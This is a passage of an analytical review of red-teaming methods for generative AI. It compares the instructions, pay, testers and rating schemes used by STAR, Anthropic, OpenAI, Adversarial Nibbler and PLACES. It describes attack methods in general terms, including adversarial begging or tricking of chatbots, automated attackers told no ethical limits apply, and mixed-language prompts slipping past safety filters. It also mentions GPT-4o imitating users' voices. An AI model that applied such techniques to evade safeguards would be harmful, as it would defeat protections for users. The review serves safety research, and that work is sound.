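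3. The use to imitate, such as looking up information or entertainment.
4. The topic, which the tester picked before starting.
5. The demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes.

In one example, the tester, posing as a person who wanted to understand something, had to get the chatbot to help someone obtain dangerous goods or services. The adversarial level was high, so the tester could beg, threaten or trick the chatbot. The tester chose only the topic, and could ask for a random suggestion if short of ideas.

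In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations this way. The conversations averaged 16 turns, whereas most of Anthropic's had between one and four. The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the targeted groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the team could not recruit enough participants from those groups.

Random assignment also lets the team compare results along any parameter later without collecting more data, because the parameters vary independently. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between races or between genders in how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes about them. When they considered race and gender together, the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A team that tested race and gender separately would have missed this. Narrow instructions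 can therefore still lead to unexpected findings, but only about combinations of items already on the list.

The team also matched its judges to the harm. Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, fact-checkers judged those about public affairs, and members of the targeted group judged attacks on that group. To test whether group membership mattered, the team had outsiders judge some conversations as well. Group members found that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, and outsiders in 39%. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%, so the 30% looks like a misprint.) The difference came mostly from hate speech, where the rates were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

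Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass without comment. Testers who attacked their own group were not significantly more successful than other testers.

Two people judged each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were two or more points apart, an arbitrator read both explanations and gave a separate rating, and the team kept all three. The written reasons often showed that the rule itself was unclear, which is useful to anyone who has to rewrite it. Some judges thought that a fictional story containing a stereotype promoted the stereotype, while others thought the story only described it. Judges also had to decide whether bull riding counts as a dangerous activity.

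Weidinger and colleagues gave their judges written rules, but the judges did not agree much more than Anthropic's had. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the team reduced it to two options. The comparison is rough because the Anthropic study used a different statistic and covered different harms, but it suggests that much of the disagreement in 2022 would have remained even if Ganguli and colleagues had defined harm.

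After each conversation, testers also recorded whether the chatbot had broken any rule other than the assigned one. When a break of any rule counts, the success rates given in an appendix are 41% for testers attacking their own group and 35% for other testers. When only the assigned rule counts, the rates are 26% and 29%. So testers looking for one harm often came across another. But they were asked only about rules in the policy, so a tester who noticed a harm outside it had no obvious place to report it.

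### What users flag and testers rarely try

Weidinger and colleagues also compared where different exercises had looked. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four collections: STAR, Anthropic's 2022 exercise, the 2023 contest at DEF CON, and real conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. A program sorted all of them into 20 clusters by similarity, and reviewers gave each cluster a name. These seven clusters show the largest contrasts:

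| Cluster | Flagged by users (3,165) | Anthropic 2022 (3,767) | DEF CON 2023 (3,883) | STAR 2024 (3,976) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 954 | 20 | 16 | 52 |
| Image analysis and software | 426 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Refusals and questions about AI training | 347 | 128 | 682 | 35 |
| Chatbot unable to respond | 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Help with malicious acts | 13 | 797 | 35 | 39 |
| Personal and financial data | 24 | 122 | 494 | 7 |
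| Gender and race bias | 65 | 140 | 45 | 1,013 |

The advice cluster contains 30% of the conversations that users flagged but at most 1.3% of those in any red-teaming collection. Three clusters (advice, image analysis and software, and conversations where the chatbot could not respond) account for almost half of the flagged conversations but less than 1% of the red-teaming conversations.

This does not mean that testers missed almost half of all harms, because users may also flag an answer for being wrong, unhelpful or dull. The conversations in which the chatbot could not respond are presumably complaints of that kind. Users also fail to flag many real harms. Someone who wants help with a crime and gets it has no reason to complain, which may be why only 67 flagged conversations fall into the two clusters about crime and malicious acts. Some of the gap is technical. For example, STAR's testers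 could not upload files. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering may also reflect differences in writing style between users and testers.

The advice cluster still deserves attention because bad advice can hurt people who use the system in good faith. Weidinger and colleagues do not report how many of the 954 conversations contained harmful advice, and finding out would require reading them. Their parameters included ordinary uses and a low level of adversariality, which might have led testers to such advice. But every instruction also included a rule to break, so even a tester posing as someone who wanted advice was trying to provoke a particular violation. Contests for harmless-looking prompts, such as Adversarial Nibbler, come closer to ordinary use, though Adversarial Nibbler covers only image generators.

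Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones. The data support a weaker claim, that open-ended instructions alone did not lead testers to cover the full range of harms. About half of the Anthropic conversations fall into three clusters, which cover help with malicious acts, crime, and creative or sexually explicit writing. Anthropic's testers concentrated on these areas without being told to. About two thirds of STAR's conversations fall into four clusters, which cover bias, racism, hatred of demographic groups and medicine, but STAR's organisers had chosen that focus. The exercises also differed in their models, testers and dates, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions.

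### Campaigns with outside experts

OpenAI relies more on choosing the right people. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company has organised campaigns with outside testers since DALL·E 2. Staff first decide which areas matter most, based on early test results, past policy problems and expected uses. For each area, they write starting questions about what could go wrong, who could be harmed and who or what would cause it. They then recruit testers with relevant experience. For GPT-4, they gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL·E 3, experience with misinformation and biased images was more relevant.

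Outside testers can add to or redefine the areas they are asked to test. In its open call for experts, OpenAI says earlier testers helped develop risk taxonomies for their own fields. The company also adjusts its instructions to the purpose of the campaign. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) distinguishes campaigns that target known violations from those that explore areas without a clear policy. For exploration, testers often get open-ended instructions and can test the model as they choose. For structured testing, they may get a fixed list of areas, descriptions of likely attackers and a set format for reporting.

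What testers can find also depends on which version of the system they use:

| Version | Useful for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safety measures | Seeing what the model can do, and searching openly for new risks | Harder to use, and behaves differently from the product |
| Unreleased model with some safety measures | Testing refusals while developers can still change them | Does not yet have its final safety behaviour |
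| Unreleased system with safety measures around the model as well | Testing some of the protections outside the model | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the released product |
| Released product | Testing everything that users encounter, including connected tools | Users have access before the results arrive |

Ahmad and colleagues warn that results from testing an early version of a model may be useless by release, because the model has since changed or the developers have added protections. Early models can also be so unhelpful that testers underestimate what the finished product will do. Still, an early version would seem a good place to look for unmapped harms, since nothing hides them. An exploratory team would probably need to test more than one version, which OpenAI sometimes does.

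The interface also affects what testers try. Testers who can connect a program directly to the model can send thousands of prompts, while those who use the consumer product are more likely to behave like ordinary users. OpenAI also has special platforms that show several outputs side by side. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen leads testers through specific tasks and produces tidier data.

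Testers trying spoken conversation with GPT-4o unexpectedly found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice. They had to hear the replies to discover this, because a judge reading a transcript would have seen nothing wrong. The imitation could help with fraud, and it is unsettling in a product that should always use one of a few preset voices. OpenAI then built an automated check for departures from the preset voice.

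OpenAI asks testers to record the prompt and output, a category, a risk level, and notes on how they chose that level. The fixed format makes it easier to turn findings into repeatable tests. For an unmapped harm, the category field helps little and the notes matter most. After the campaign, staff check whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

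Ahmad and colleagues report examples, such as the imitated voices and gaps in DALL·E 3's protections against misleading images. They do not count how many findings fell outside existing policies or compare open campaigns with structured ones, so readers cannot tell how much the instructions contributed and how much was due to the testers' expertise or the newness of the system. Campaigns of this kind are also expensive, and the testers may have their own interests, since early access can give them an advantage in research or business.

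### Changing only the wording

None of these exercises changed only the instructions. Feffer and colleagues did so in a simulation, after reviewing how instructions differ in practice. Of the 228 exercises and methods in their review, 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and from a general request for bad behaviour to one named risk with its own subcategories.

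The review identifies thirteen ways in which instructions vary. Four concern the wording: how specific the harm is, how long the text is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system they attack, the limits on what they may do, their role, how results are scored, the reporting format, the time or number of attempts available, whether everyone works at the same time, and the incentives. Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm may differ in almost all of these ways.

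For the simulation, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, all written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to someone's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broad version named only that category, the intermediate version named loss of life, and the specific version added instructions for making a particular poison.

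The same model then wrote 100 attack prompts from each set, and a standard program refined them through repeated attempts. The team tried them on five target models whose weights are public, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. After removing faulty replies, the team had 20,812 results:

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
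|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For autonomy and physical harm, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the intermediate level and then rose to 22.7%. Refusals are one likely reason for the fall. For physical harm, the success rate against GLM-5.2, the largest target, was 13.9% with broad instructions but only about 5% with either of the more detailed versions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals, while vaguer requests got through.

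Another explanation is that broad instructions let the attacker choose an easier target. An attacker told to cause physical harm can settle for something milder than a lethal poison and still succeed. If so, automated attackers would be drifting towards easy harms as human testers do, and the success rate would rise because it gives severe and mild harms the same weight.

Instruction length had the strongest statistical effect. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once Feffer and colleagues adjusted for the other differences. Medium-length instructions did worst both before and after the adjustment. The team suggests that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones supply helpful context, while medium ones do neither.

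The results for examples and definitions are less certain. The team compared templates that already had these features with templates that did not, rather than adding or removing them. There were only five templates, and they also differed in other ways, so one unusually weak or strong template could produce the whole effect. The result for definitions was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The result for length is less certain too, because the team measured length after the rewriting instead of setting it in advance. The results for the harm and the level of detail are more reliable because the team varied both deliberately.

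A typical change in the harm named altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as a typical change of target model, which altered them by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues repeated the tests with an unnamed proprietary model, first as the attacker and then as the target, and found the same main patterns. They conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions used in the tests.

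These results apply to language models following instructions written for people, and human testers might respond differently. Research on creativity since the 1950s has found that telling people to be creative can help, but that the effect depends on the task and the rest of the instructions. Feffer and colleagues present the simulation as a reason to run such studies with human testers, not as a replacement for them.

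A bigger limitation for unmapped harms is that the simulation counted successful attacks, not new kinds of harm. Instructions that led an attacker to repeat one reliable trick would score better than instructions that led it to one harm nobody had thought of and then to many failures. The study is therefore good evidence that wording affects results, but it doesn't show which wording an exploratory team should use. To find that out, someone would have to read the outputs from each set of instructions and count the different kinds of harm.

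### Pay, time and rules of engagement

Testers also respond to how they are paid. Most of Anthropic's crowdworkers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per set of five conversations and could complete at least two sets an hour, or about six minutes per conversation. A tester who reuses a template earns more per hour this way than one who stops to think of something new, and Ganguli and colleagues blame this incentive for some of the repetitive attacks. STAR's organisers paid for time so that testers had no reason to rush, and conversations averaged almost twelve minutes. They also asked for longer conversations, so pay does not explain all of the extra time.

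Some harms take time to appear. A tester who moves on after six minutes is unlikely to find out whether a chatbot slowly discourages someone from seeking help. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, human testers had from thirty minutes to two weeks. The simulation kept time and attempts fixed, so it doesn't show how much a longer limit would help.

Rules of engagement, which set out what testers may and may not do, also limit the search. Ganguli and colleagues limited each conversation to one topic, which makes transcripts easier to label but excludes any harm that arises when a conversation moves from one subject to another. Gray Swan told professional testers to document that destructive actions were possible without carrying them out, which protects the system and preserves the finding. Instructions for automated attackers, by contrast, usually state that no ethical or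 legal limits apply, because the model might otherwise refuse the work.

Organisers can also pay testers to find surprising errors. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tested this in 2011 on classifiers that identified web pages with hate speech or adult content. They were concerned with "unknown unknowns", cases where a classifier is confident and wrong, which random checks rarely find. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time, an inspector has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier has passed as harmless.

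The early versions of the scheme failed. At first, workers received a tiny fee for submitting web addresses and up to 50 cents for each one the classifier got wrong. They waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so they could not tell what was working. When the team added instant feedback from the classifier, workers looked for the easiest errors to find, which were harmless pages it had labelled as hateful. Some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming the classifier was wrong. The team then divided the work into two tasks, one for each type of error, so that it could reject irrelevant submissions immediately.

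In the final version, a worker earned the full 50-cent bonus for a page that the classifier got wrong with complete confidence, and less if its confidence was lower. More than 25% of the adult-content pages that workers submitted exposed an error, compared with 16% of pages in a random sample weighted towards uncertain cases. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%. In about a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been fully confident that an offensive page was harmless. The errors also shared patterns, which suggests that workers had found whole areas that the classifier missed.

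This is encouraging evidence that payment can direct people towards surprising failures, but the scheme would need changes to work for unmapped harms. It paid workers for any page that exposed such a failure, even if other workers had already submitted many similar ones. It also assumed that everyone could agree on what hate speech was, so it was a case 1 search. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet applied such incentives to human red teaming of generative AI.

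Organisers could adapt it by paying testers when an automated judge confidently passes an output that human reviewers find harmful. This would reward testers for finding harms the judge was not built to detect, including those missing from the list. The organisers would need reviewers who could object to anything, as Anthropic's testers could, and would have to deal with the resulting disagreement. They would also need to reduce the bonus for repeats, which means deciding when two harms are of the same kind.

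*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a related method that gives workers more direction. A program learns simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then shows workers one of these rules as a challenge. Workers know where to look but still have to think of the example themselves. This is a compromise between open and narrow instructions, although it too was designed for models that sort things into known classes.

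Automated testers are easier to reward for novelty than human testers, as the curiosity-driven methods show. OpenAI first has a more capable model suggest specific goals, such as getting advice on stealing a car, then rewards the tester for both success and novelty. This produces more varied attacks that still work, but the harm each one seeks has already been named. To reward a new kind of harm, the program would have to compare the outputs as well as the attacks.

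## Who the testers are and how their findings become new harm categories

At a red-teaming workshop in Kano, Nigeria, an image generator produced a picture of a cat's eye from a prompt in Nigerian Pidgin. Some of the students called the picture harmful because people there associate cats with witchcraft. Most testers from elsewhere would not have flagged it. Red teaming uncovers an unmapped harm only if a tester recognizes the output as harmful, so the choice of testers matters even when the instructions and pay are right.

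The workshop was part of PLACES, a project that Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues ran with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India (*Going PLACES*, 2026). It reused the interface of the Adversarial Nibbler contest, so the two exercises show what different people find with much the same tool.

### An open contest

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest's first round, which ran from July to October 2023. A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from five image generators, in random order and without the models' names. If a picture looked harmful, the participant selected it and answered four questions: what trick the prompt used, how to reword the prompt to describe the picture accurately, what harm the picture showed, and which social group it targeted. The question about harm offered four deliberately broad types, plus "Other" with a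 box for an explanation.

The rewording question is useful for unmapped harms because answering it means describing how the output differs from what the person typed, which doesn't require a harm category.

Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted prompt-image pairs, typically three each. One person tried about 7,161 prompts and supplied 566 of the 1,518 pairs (37%), so the team analyzed only a random sample of that person's work. According to website statistics, more than half of the participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024) reported in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* that a second round then sought out communities in sub-Saharan Africa.

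Five professional raters, trained in safety policy, judged every submitted pair. Submitters and raters could each choose more than one harm type:

| Harm type | Submitters | At least 1 of 5 raters | At least 3 of 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |
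| Other | 94 | 278 | 38 |

The participants and raters largely agreed about nudity but hardly at all about stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and concede that the raters were probably less diverse than the participants. Automated classifiers also handled sexual content much better than bias. They missed fewer than 1% of the pictures that at least two raters had labelled sexual, but 39% of the violent ones and 13 of the 21 that showed bias.

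The scoring may have made this worse. A submission earned 0.2 points for each rater who found the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, so a participant who noticed a harm the raters did not recognise earned nothing for it. A bonus for variety multiplied the points, so it could not help a submission that had scored zero. This scoring suits an exploratory exercise poorly because it rewards finding harms that raters already recognise. More than half of the submissions were sexual images, which were also the surest way to score.

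### The same interface at four universities

PLACES recruited students through universities in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), and two Indian cities, Mangalore in Karnataka and Phagwara in Punjab. None of these cities is a national capital, and in India the team avoided metropolitan areas. Each university had up to 15 lecturers as supervisors, up to 200 students, and 12 weeks to produce 5,000 prompts. The budget was $120 to $150 per person. The Indian universities paid fixed amounts and set weekly quotas, while those in Ghana and Nigeria paid per prompt.

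Training began with online workshops on AI safety and known types of harm. At in-person sessions, students then brainstormed prompts from local metaphors and symbols that a model might misread. During the collection, supervisors gave daily guidance and checked the submissions. The research team met supervisors every week and sent them lists of good and bad examples every month. The team discouraged red paint as a stand-in for blood, requests for national flowers, and short prompts such as "Indian man".

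| | Nibbler, first round | Nibbler, full dataset | PLACES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-image pairs | 1,518 | 3,025 | 26,139 |
| Unique prompts | 1,240 | 2,396 | 20,553 |
| Submitters | 88 | 104 | 524 |

The PLACES team used the figures for the full Nibbler dataset in its comparison. The count of 524 is probably a little low, because most of the Karnataka records no longer identify who submitted them.

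Only 83 prompts appear in both PLACES and Nibbler. On a map that places similar prompts close together, the two datasets overlap around violence and sexual scenes. Much of Nibbler lies in a separate area, but most of the prompts there came from one submitter, so the contest may look broad partly because of one person's unusual interests.

The mix of harms also changed, with stereotypes and bias the most common type in PLACES and sexual images rare. The students used between 25 and 55 languages at each site, compared with 21 in Nibbler. But 74% of Nibbler prompts had at least one culturally specific term, compared with 58% in PLACES. Many of Nibbler's references were to art, and artists' names are among the words most closely linked to its sexual images, so part of its higher share may come from a habit of adding painters' names to prompts. PLACES had more references to food, ritual, social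 life, places and law.

Who the testers were does not explain all of this. PLACES also used different image generators, paid its participants, had a supervisor at hand and advised participants each month to write about local life. That advice alone would have raised the number of local references, but it could not have supplied their content. A research team in New York is unlikely to know that a picture of Ga fishermen at work on a Tuesday breaks a taboo in Ghana.

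Mixing languages in a prompt seems to make safety filters inconsistent more than it helps prompts get past them. Many students mixed English with a local language, and the PLACES team tested whether this helped their prompts pass the filters. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, flagged about 5.5% of the mixed prompts once they were translated into English, and 39% of those had passed in their original form. That means 2.1% of all the mixed prompts were flagged only in English, but 1.6% were flagged only in the mixed version. For a second classifier, the figures were 5.3% only in English and 5.0% only in the mixed version.

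### From comments to categories

About 15.3% of the PLACES submissions, or some 4,000, included a comment in the participant's own words. The share was between 15% and 22% in Ghana, Karnataka and Punjab but only 0.3% in Nigeria, or around 15 comments. The team left Nigeria out of this part of the analysis. Pay per prompt cannot fully explain Nigeria's low share, because participants in Ghana were also paid that way. The cat's eye was recorded because students discussed it in a workshop, and an exercise that relied only on the form could easily have missed it.

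The team turned the comments from the other three regions into categories in five steps:

1. It collected the explanations that participants had written after choosing "Other" for the type of harm or the attack.
2. For each region, it gave a language model the prompts and comments and asked for 20 themes that the four listed harm types did not cover, with examples of each.
3. It asked for 20 new themes twice more, which produced 60 clusters per region with up to ten prompts in each.
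4. Two of the authors independently read the clusters and tagged what they saw. They ignored the model's own descriptions, so as not to be influenced, and discarded clusters that made no sense.
5. They merged their two lists of tags through discussion, matched them to existing taxonomies where they could, and dropped any tag that appeared fewer than five times.

Many of the tags fit existing research categories. The most common failure was erasure, in which a model replaces something local with a generic or Western version. In the images, the goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of a veena, and Indian street food became burgers and fries. When a student asked for an Ewe surgeon (the Ewe are a Ghanaian ethnic group), the model drew a white man operating on a sheep.

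Other comments did not fit, so Rastogi and colleagues grouped them under "normative dissonance", a mismatch between the harms in safety guidelines and the moral boundaries of a community. The category has three main parts. Some pictures showed breaches of religious norms, such as people wearing sandals in a temple or a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple. Some showed breaches of local law or custom, such as peacocks kept as pets in India, or a child shaking hands with an elder when the student expected the child to touch the elder's feet. Others showed omens and taboos, including a broken mirror, a monitor lizard in the house, and a man waving with his left hand.

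Nibbler's participants had already submitted pictures like some of these, showing people breaking religious food rules. Its organisers also sorted free-text answers into themes, but the kind of category they produced partly depended on the question participants were answering. They analysed answers about attacks, so they classed a breach of religious practice as a strategy for attacking a model, while the PLACES team analysed comments about harm and classed a similar picture as a type of harm.

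Students saw 12 pictures side by side, so they could also notice patterns that no single image shows. One reported that a prompt for a bride at an Indian wedding produced only North Indian ceremonies, and others reported that pictures of gods worshipped in India always showed Hindu gods. These are case 3 harms, but the form recorded one picture at a time, so the patterns appear only in the students' comments.

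### Whether three rounds exhausted the themes

By the third round, the language model's themes overlapped heavily with its earlier ones. Rastogi and colleagues took this as a sign that the themes were exhausted, and they write in an appendix that the repeated requests helped ensure they missed nothing. In their discussion of limitations, however, they say they could check that each cluster reflected real comments but not whether the model had systematically missed some themes, and they worry that it may have overlooked coherent non-Western ones.

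The second position is the right one. Social scientists often stop collecting data when new material no longer changes their categories, a point they call saturation. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, stopped recruiting on this basis after interviewing 28 people who attacked language models, mostly for their own reasons. Each new interviewee could have contradicted the earlier ones. In the three PLACES rounds, by contrast, the same model reread the same comments, so the overlap may mean only that the model could not draw any more distinctions.

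Saturation also depends on whom the researchers ask. Of the 28 people that Inie and colleagues interviewed, 24 gave their gender as male, and many had advanced degrees. Interviewing a different group might have changed categories that seemed settled. The PLACES participants were all university students, who were probably younger, better educated and more familiar with Western media than their neighbours. The sessions and materials were in English.

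The later steps narrowed the results further. Sixty clusters of up to ten prompts hold at most 600 examples per region, but Ghana and Punjab each had around 1,400 commented submissions, so many comments probably never reached a human coder. The team also dropped tags with fewer than five examples, which would have excluded the cat's eye. That cutoff is sensible for describing common patterns, but a newly noticed harm may well start with one or two reports.

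A stronger check would have taken little work. Two people could have read a few hundred comments drawn at random from outside the clusters and counted how many needed a new tag. The team could also have held back one month's submissions or rerun the clustering with a different model. Statistical methods can estimate how many categories remain unseen, but they require counts of rare findings, including those that PLACES dropped.

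### Whether every offence is a safety failure

A developer with a complete list of what offended people would still have to decide what to do about it. Rastogi and colleagues describe the mismatch of norms without judging it, and they leave open how a model should respond.

Those who would treat such reports as safety failures can argue that nudity is on every list of harms because the people who wrote the lists thought it mattered. A community more worried about desecration could fairly ask why its concern counts as a mere preference. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask who gets to define problematic behaviour and whose interests the testing protects. Drawing on 26 interviews and three public events, they point out that the public is usually invited to test systems that companies have already built, not to shape them earlier. If developers then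 dismiss what people report because it fits no category, even this limited role means little. Some of the offences are also close to recognised harms, since a picture of pork inside a mosque, for example, could be used to harass people wherever it is posted.

However, many of the reported pictures show what the student requested. Several prompts asked for a Hindu man eating beef. Some Hindus do eat beef, and a generator that refused to show it would erase them, which is a harm on the same list. Historians, journalists and novelists need pictures of people breaking rules. Showing something is also not the same as endorsing it. A global product that avoided everything any community considers unlucky would have to refuse ordinary subjects, such as black cats.

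Members of the same community can also disagree about what is harmful. One student reported a picture of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad, which others might see as a pleasant sign of neighbourliness. The research team's monthly examples of good submissions included prompts that portrayed Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, as a supporter of all genders. The harm could be that this misrepresents a politician, or that some people consider support for transgender people an insult. A developer that adopted the second view as a safety rule would harm a different minority. Some reports also don't draw on local knowledge. One participant objected to someone chewing gum in Singapore, but none of the four universities is there.

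No single rule resolves all of these cases, but it helps to ask whether the prompt requested the offensive element. Someone who asks for a man waving and gets a left-handed wave, or asks for a child playing and gets a child labouring on a building site, did not choose the offence, and correcting the image takes nothing away from anyone. Whether to fulfil a request for the offensive element itself is a policy question, and the answer may reasonably differ between a children's app in Punjab and a tool for news illustrators.

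Testers can also record a harm category without deciding whether to ban what falls in it. For example, they can list "ominous symbols in Ghana" as a category, count how often the symbols appear unprompted, and leave others to decide whether anything should change. If the team tries to decide policy while findings are being reported, it loses the evidence it would need to make that decision later.

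PLACES shows less about how many people in Cape Coast or Mangalore would share each objection. The dataset records what students and lecturers found harmful, and a local supervisor checked their submissions. Classifier results do not help much to show whether others would agree. ShieldGemma 2, an image classifier, passed 55% of all the pictures and 85% of those that students had marked as sexually explicit. One student objected to "sexual intimacy" in a picture of two people sharing an umbrella. The students may have had a stricter standard than the classifier, or the classifier may have missed real problems.

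### When disagreement is information

The best evidence on which people notice which harms comes from a later study of Nibbler's pictures. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 of the prompt-image pairs for a dataset called DIVE. They recruited roughly equal numbers from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and people from 20 to 30 of these groups rated each pair. Each person scored how harmful they found the picture and how harmful they thought others would find it.

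Agreement was low, at 0.24 out of a possible 1, partly because the team had deliberately preferred pairs that already divided Nibbler's submitters and professional raters. The figure therefore applies to hard cases, not to image safety in general.

Raters' backgrounds made a modest difference. If a Black rater and a White rater are picked at random, the Black rater gives the higher score for personal harm 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure is 55% for women and men, and 50.3% for the youngest and oldest raters, which is statistically detectable but negligible in practice. The gaps narrowed when raters estimated the harm to others. Most disagreement was evidently between individuals rather than groups.

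Small differences can still change whether a picture is flagged. The team simulated the usual procedure, in which about five people rate a picture and their average rating decides the result. Of the 450 bias pairs, all-South Asian, all-Latinx and all-Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 (5% or 6%) that a panel of everyone else would probably have passed. A team with the wrong panel would not know it had missed those pairs.

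The professional raters and two automated classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias pairs. Rastogi and colleagues found that these judges missed many bias harms that the broader group saw, which supports the idea that Nibbler's 407 reports of stereotypes were not simply mistakes. The size of the gap is uncertain because the team took the higher of each person's two scores, which favours a finding of harm. The team also did not know the professionals' backgrounds, so it could not tell whether training or life experience made them stricter about what counts as bias.

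Some disagreement is just error, as when people click through without looking, misread the prompt or do not know a reference. DIVE used attention checks to identify careless raters and left about 3,200 of its 35,164 evaluations out of the main results. It also offered an "unsure" option for people who lacked the context or could not make out the picture. Nibbler added a particularly useful requirement that validators who judged a picture safe state why someone else might find it unsafe.

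After those checks, a lone objection could still be noise, a personal quirk or the first report of a real problem. The team can't tell which from numbers alone. An explanation that another person can check is better evidence, as is a similar objection from new raters with the same background. If a rater changes their mind once someone explains the symbol, they had lacked the knowledge to judge it. If they understand the symbol and still do not mind it, the disagreement is about values, and averaging the ratings would hide a disagreement the team needs to know about. STAR preserves this information by keeping every rating alongside the arbitrator's.

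Language models do not yet substitute well for the missing people. The DIVE team told a small model to rate pictures as a member of each group would. Its scores correlated at 0.23 with those of real members, up from 0.02 without such instructions but still far too low for the model to replace them. A larger model might do better.

### What the work does to testers

The people most likely to recognise a harm are often the people it targets, so finding it means showing it to them. In Punjab, PLACES paid for access to a mental health counsellor, and about 39% of the students used it. Because the counselling was free, some students may have used it for reasons unrelated to the pictures, but 39% is still high for an exercise that steered people away from gore and told them they could leave at any time.

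Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming strains people differently from content moderation. Moderators review what others have made, whereas testers have to think like a racist or an abuser, coax harmful material out of the system, write down what is wrong with it and start again. Testers in earlier research reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness, even though they knew they were talking to a machine. Pendse and colleagues also cite a virtual reality experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress while giving electric shocks to a character they knew was not real.

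Much of this argument rests on analogy, including with soldiers and slaughterhouse workers, who, unlike testers, harm living beings. Anthropic's crowdworkers said they enjoyed their task, but they chose their own topics and could stop, so we can't infer from their answers how people with an assigned subject and a weekly quota feel. Gillespie and colleagues note that the public knows little about the psychological harm of red teaming, and confidentiality agreements make it harder for testers to talk about it.

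Distress also limits what an exercise can find. Tired or upset testers will avoid the worst subjects, and those who leave may be the ones who recognised the most harm. Organisers can reduce exposure. DIVE showed only the prompt until the rater chose to see the picture, and its sessions averaged 37 minutes. Nibbler blurred images for its validators, and PLACES advised short sessions, frequent breaks and talking to others. Pendse and colleagues look for further methods among actors, therapists and conflict photographers, whose professions have had longer to learn how to take on a disturbing role or record suffering and then detach from it.

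All of these measures take testing time, and some hide what the tester is there to notice. A rater who skips a picture leaves no judgement of it. Rotating testers out after a few weeks is easy when anyone can do the testing, but much harder when only a handful of the available testers know the language, the religion and the neighbourhood.

Workplaces also limit which harms testers find. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work. They were between 20 and 35 years old, only two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience. Such teams often missed subtle risks to vulnerable users until after release. More testing by the same group, mostly young men, would probably not have revealed how a product affects a lonely pensioner, for example.

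## Systems that take images as input

Some systems that take images as input answer in text about a picture, as a chatbot does when a user uploads a photograph of a rash. Others edit the picture or turn it into a new image or a video. Both are harder to test than systems that take only text, because the harm often depends on the combination of the picture, the request and facts that appear in neither.

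Suppose a chatbot replies, "Yes, that one is safe to eat." The reply is helpful if the user photographed a field mushroom but could be fatal if they photographed a death cap. Anyone judging the reply has to see the picture and know something about mushrooms.

When a system edits images, a judge who sees the original picture, the request and the output may still not know enough to tell whether the edit is harmful. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman in a dress and asks for the same woman in a bikini. The edit harms nobody if she is a model who agreed to it for a swimwear catalogue, but it is abusive if she is a colleague who knows nothing about it. The picture, the request and the output can be identical in both situations. In practice the team is in case 3, because the output doesn't show whether the woman agreed. This is true even though most developers have a category for sexual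 images made without consent, which makes the problem look like case 1, a listed harm with unknown triggers.

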